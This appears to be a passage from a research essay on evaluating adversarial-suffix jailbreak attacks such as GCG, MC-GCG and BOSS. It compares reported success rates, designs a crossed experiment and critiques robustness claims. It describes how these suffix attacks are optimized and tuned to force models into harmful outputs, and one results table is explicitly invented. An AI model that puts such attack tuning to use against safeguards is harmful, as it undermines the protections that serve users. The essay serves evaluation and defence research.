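The agents in *Claudini* had more freedom than a tuning program because they could also combine methods. Claude reached a training loss of 0.12 on Qwen-2.5-7B when it started with all the earlier attacks and their results, compared with 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access. *Claudini* attributes most of the agents' progress to recombining existing components and adjusting their settings, which makes it difficult to credit the final gains to any one rule.

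### The same baseline in two papers

GCG's own success rate varies a good deal between papers, even when the main settings match. In *TACS*, Xiao reports an ASR of 30.8% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In their paper on BOSS, Xiao and colleagues report 43.7%. The papers share an author, and both optimize a universal suffix on 20 HarmBench requests for 500 steps with 128 candidates per step. They also use the same 200 test requests and the same judge. Several other parts of the setup differ or are unclear:

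| | *TACS* | BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| GCG's ASR | 30.8% | 43.7% |
| Runs | Number not given | Three seeds, standard deviation 1.2 points |
| Target in the loss | Two tokens | An affirmative opening of unstated length |
| Prompt | Not shown | Optimized tokens first, desired opening stated |
| Number of optimized tokens | Not given | 20 |

The target and the prompt could easily account for the 13-point difference. In Yang and colleagues' GJO experiments on the same model, shortening the loss lowered GCG's ASR by about 30 points, and stating the opening in the prompt raised it by about as much. The Llama 2 results in *TACS* also include the unexplained match with earlier figures, so the paper's baseline may not be reliable either.

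Chance is another possible cause, but papers report very different amounts of variation in GCG's results. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 14.7 points over three runs, compared with 1.2 in the BOSS experiments. If the true value were 14.7 and the results followed a normal distribution, three runs would have a standard deviation of 1.2 or less under 1% of the time, so the two setups probably differ in some way that affects the stability of the search.

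MC-GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat differed widely between two experimental setups. It was 29.8% in the BOSS experiments, 14 points below GCG, but its developers reported 100%, 46 points above GCG. The results don't contradict each other, because the developers optimized a separate suffix for each request, whereas BOSS tests one suffix on all requests. A published ASR can therefore serve as the baseline for a new attack only if the new experiment closely copies the old setup. Otherwise, the measured gain combines the return and path effects with the effect of the change in setup.

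### Crossing proposal and acceptance rules

To measure an acceptance rule's contribution, a researcher would have to test each proposal rule with each acceptance rule while keeping everything else fixed. A small version could use GCG's single swaps and MC-GCG's merged swaps as proposals, with the batch-minimum and elitist rules for acceptance. nanoGCG already provides the batch-minimum rule with a buffer size of zero and the elitist rule with a buffer size of one. The following mean best-seen losses are invented.

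| Proposals | Batch-minimum rule | Elitist rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single swaps | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Merged swaps | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In this example, the elitist rule lowers the loss by 0.10 with single swaps but does not lower it with merged swaps. A paper that introduced both changes at once would report a gain of 0.15, but the credit given to each change would depend on which was made first. If the acceptance rule changed first, it would get credit for 0.10 and the proposals for 0.05. If the proposals changed first, they would get credit for all 0.15. Only the complete table shows that the effect of each change depends on the other.

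Every combination should return its best-seen suffix, so that the return effect is the same for all of them, but the logs should also include the last suffix. The objective, starting suffixes, requests and compute have to match. Equal step counts don't guarantee equal compute, because MC-GCG evaluates extra candidates at each step and an elitist search can reuse its gradient after rejecting a batch. Each combination also needs the same amount of tuning, because GCG's default settings were chosen for the batch-minimum rule and an elitist search may need longer token lists to avoid stalling.

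Pairing the runs would save compute. Both acceptance rules would start from the same suffix with the same seed, and the researcher would analyse the difference within each pair. Suppose losses have a standard deviation of 1.9, as GCG's did on Qwen-2.5-7B in *Claudini*, and the true effect is 0.25. Detecting it with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 900 independent runs per rule. If paired runs had a correlation of 0.8, about 180 pairs would be enough. A high correlation is plausible because two runs with the same seed are identical until their first different decision, but it may weaken in long runs.

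Before running the crossed experiment, researchers can log the losses of ordinary GCG runs, which takes less compute. Apart from ties, the elitist rule changes only runs that regress, so the share of runs with at least one regression is an upper limit on the share it could change. The crossed experiment is worth running if nearly all runs regress, but if only 5% do under a given setup, the rule can't explain a 20-point gain in ASR.

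The result will probably depend on the batch size and the length of the run, since both affect how often GCG regresses. At a minimum, the experiment should include a small and a large batch, and record the loss at several points in the run. It should also include targets of varying difficulty, such as harmless sentences and random strings, which would be harder to force. A researcher could check for an exact match to either kind of target without a judge.

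### What untuned attacks mean for robustness claims

An ASR measured with one attack is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. If a defence reduces the ASR of GCG with default settings from 60% to 20%, it may have made the model safer or only made those settings unsuitable. Two sources of weakness in the attack can be removed by testing the defended model with the best suffix seen during the search, which takes almost no extra compute, and by tuning the attack on that model. Settings tuned on other models are a poor substitute, as ADC's results on Llama 2 show.

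*Claudini* argues that a defence should at least withstand attacks that AI agents have developed against it. This test is no longer expensive for a research group, since each single-agent run used five A100 GPUs and a standard subscription costing at most $200 a month.

An untuned attack can rank models in the wrong order. With default settings, GCG had its highest loss on Qwen-2.5-7B, so that model looked like the hardest of the five to control. One of the agent-designed methods had its lowest loss on that model and its highest on Llama-2-7B. The task was to force random strings, which doesn't test safety training, but a defender who compares two models' refusals using a single untuned attack could misrank them in the same way.
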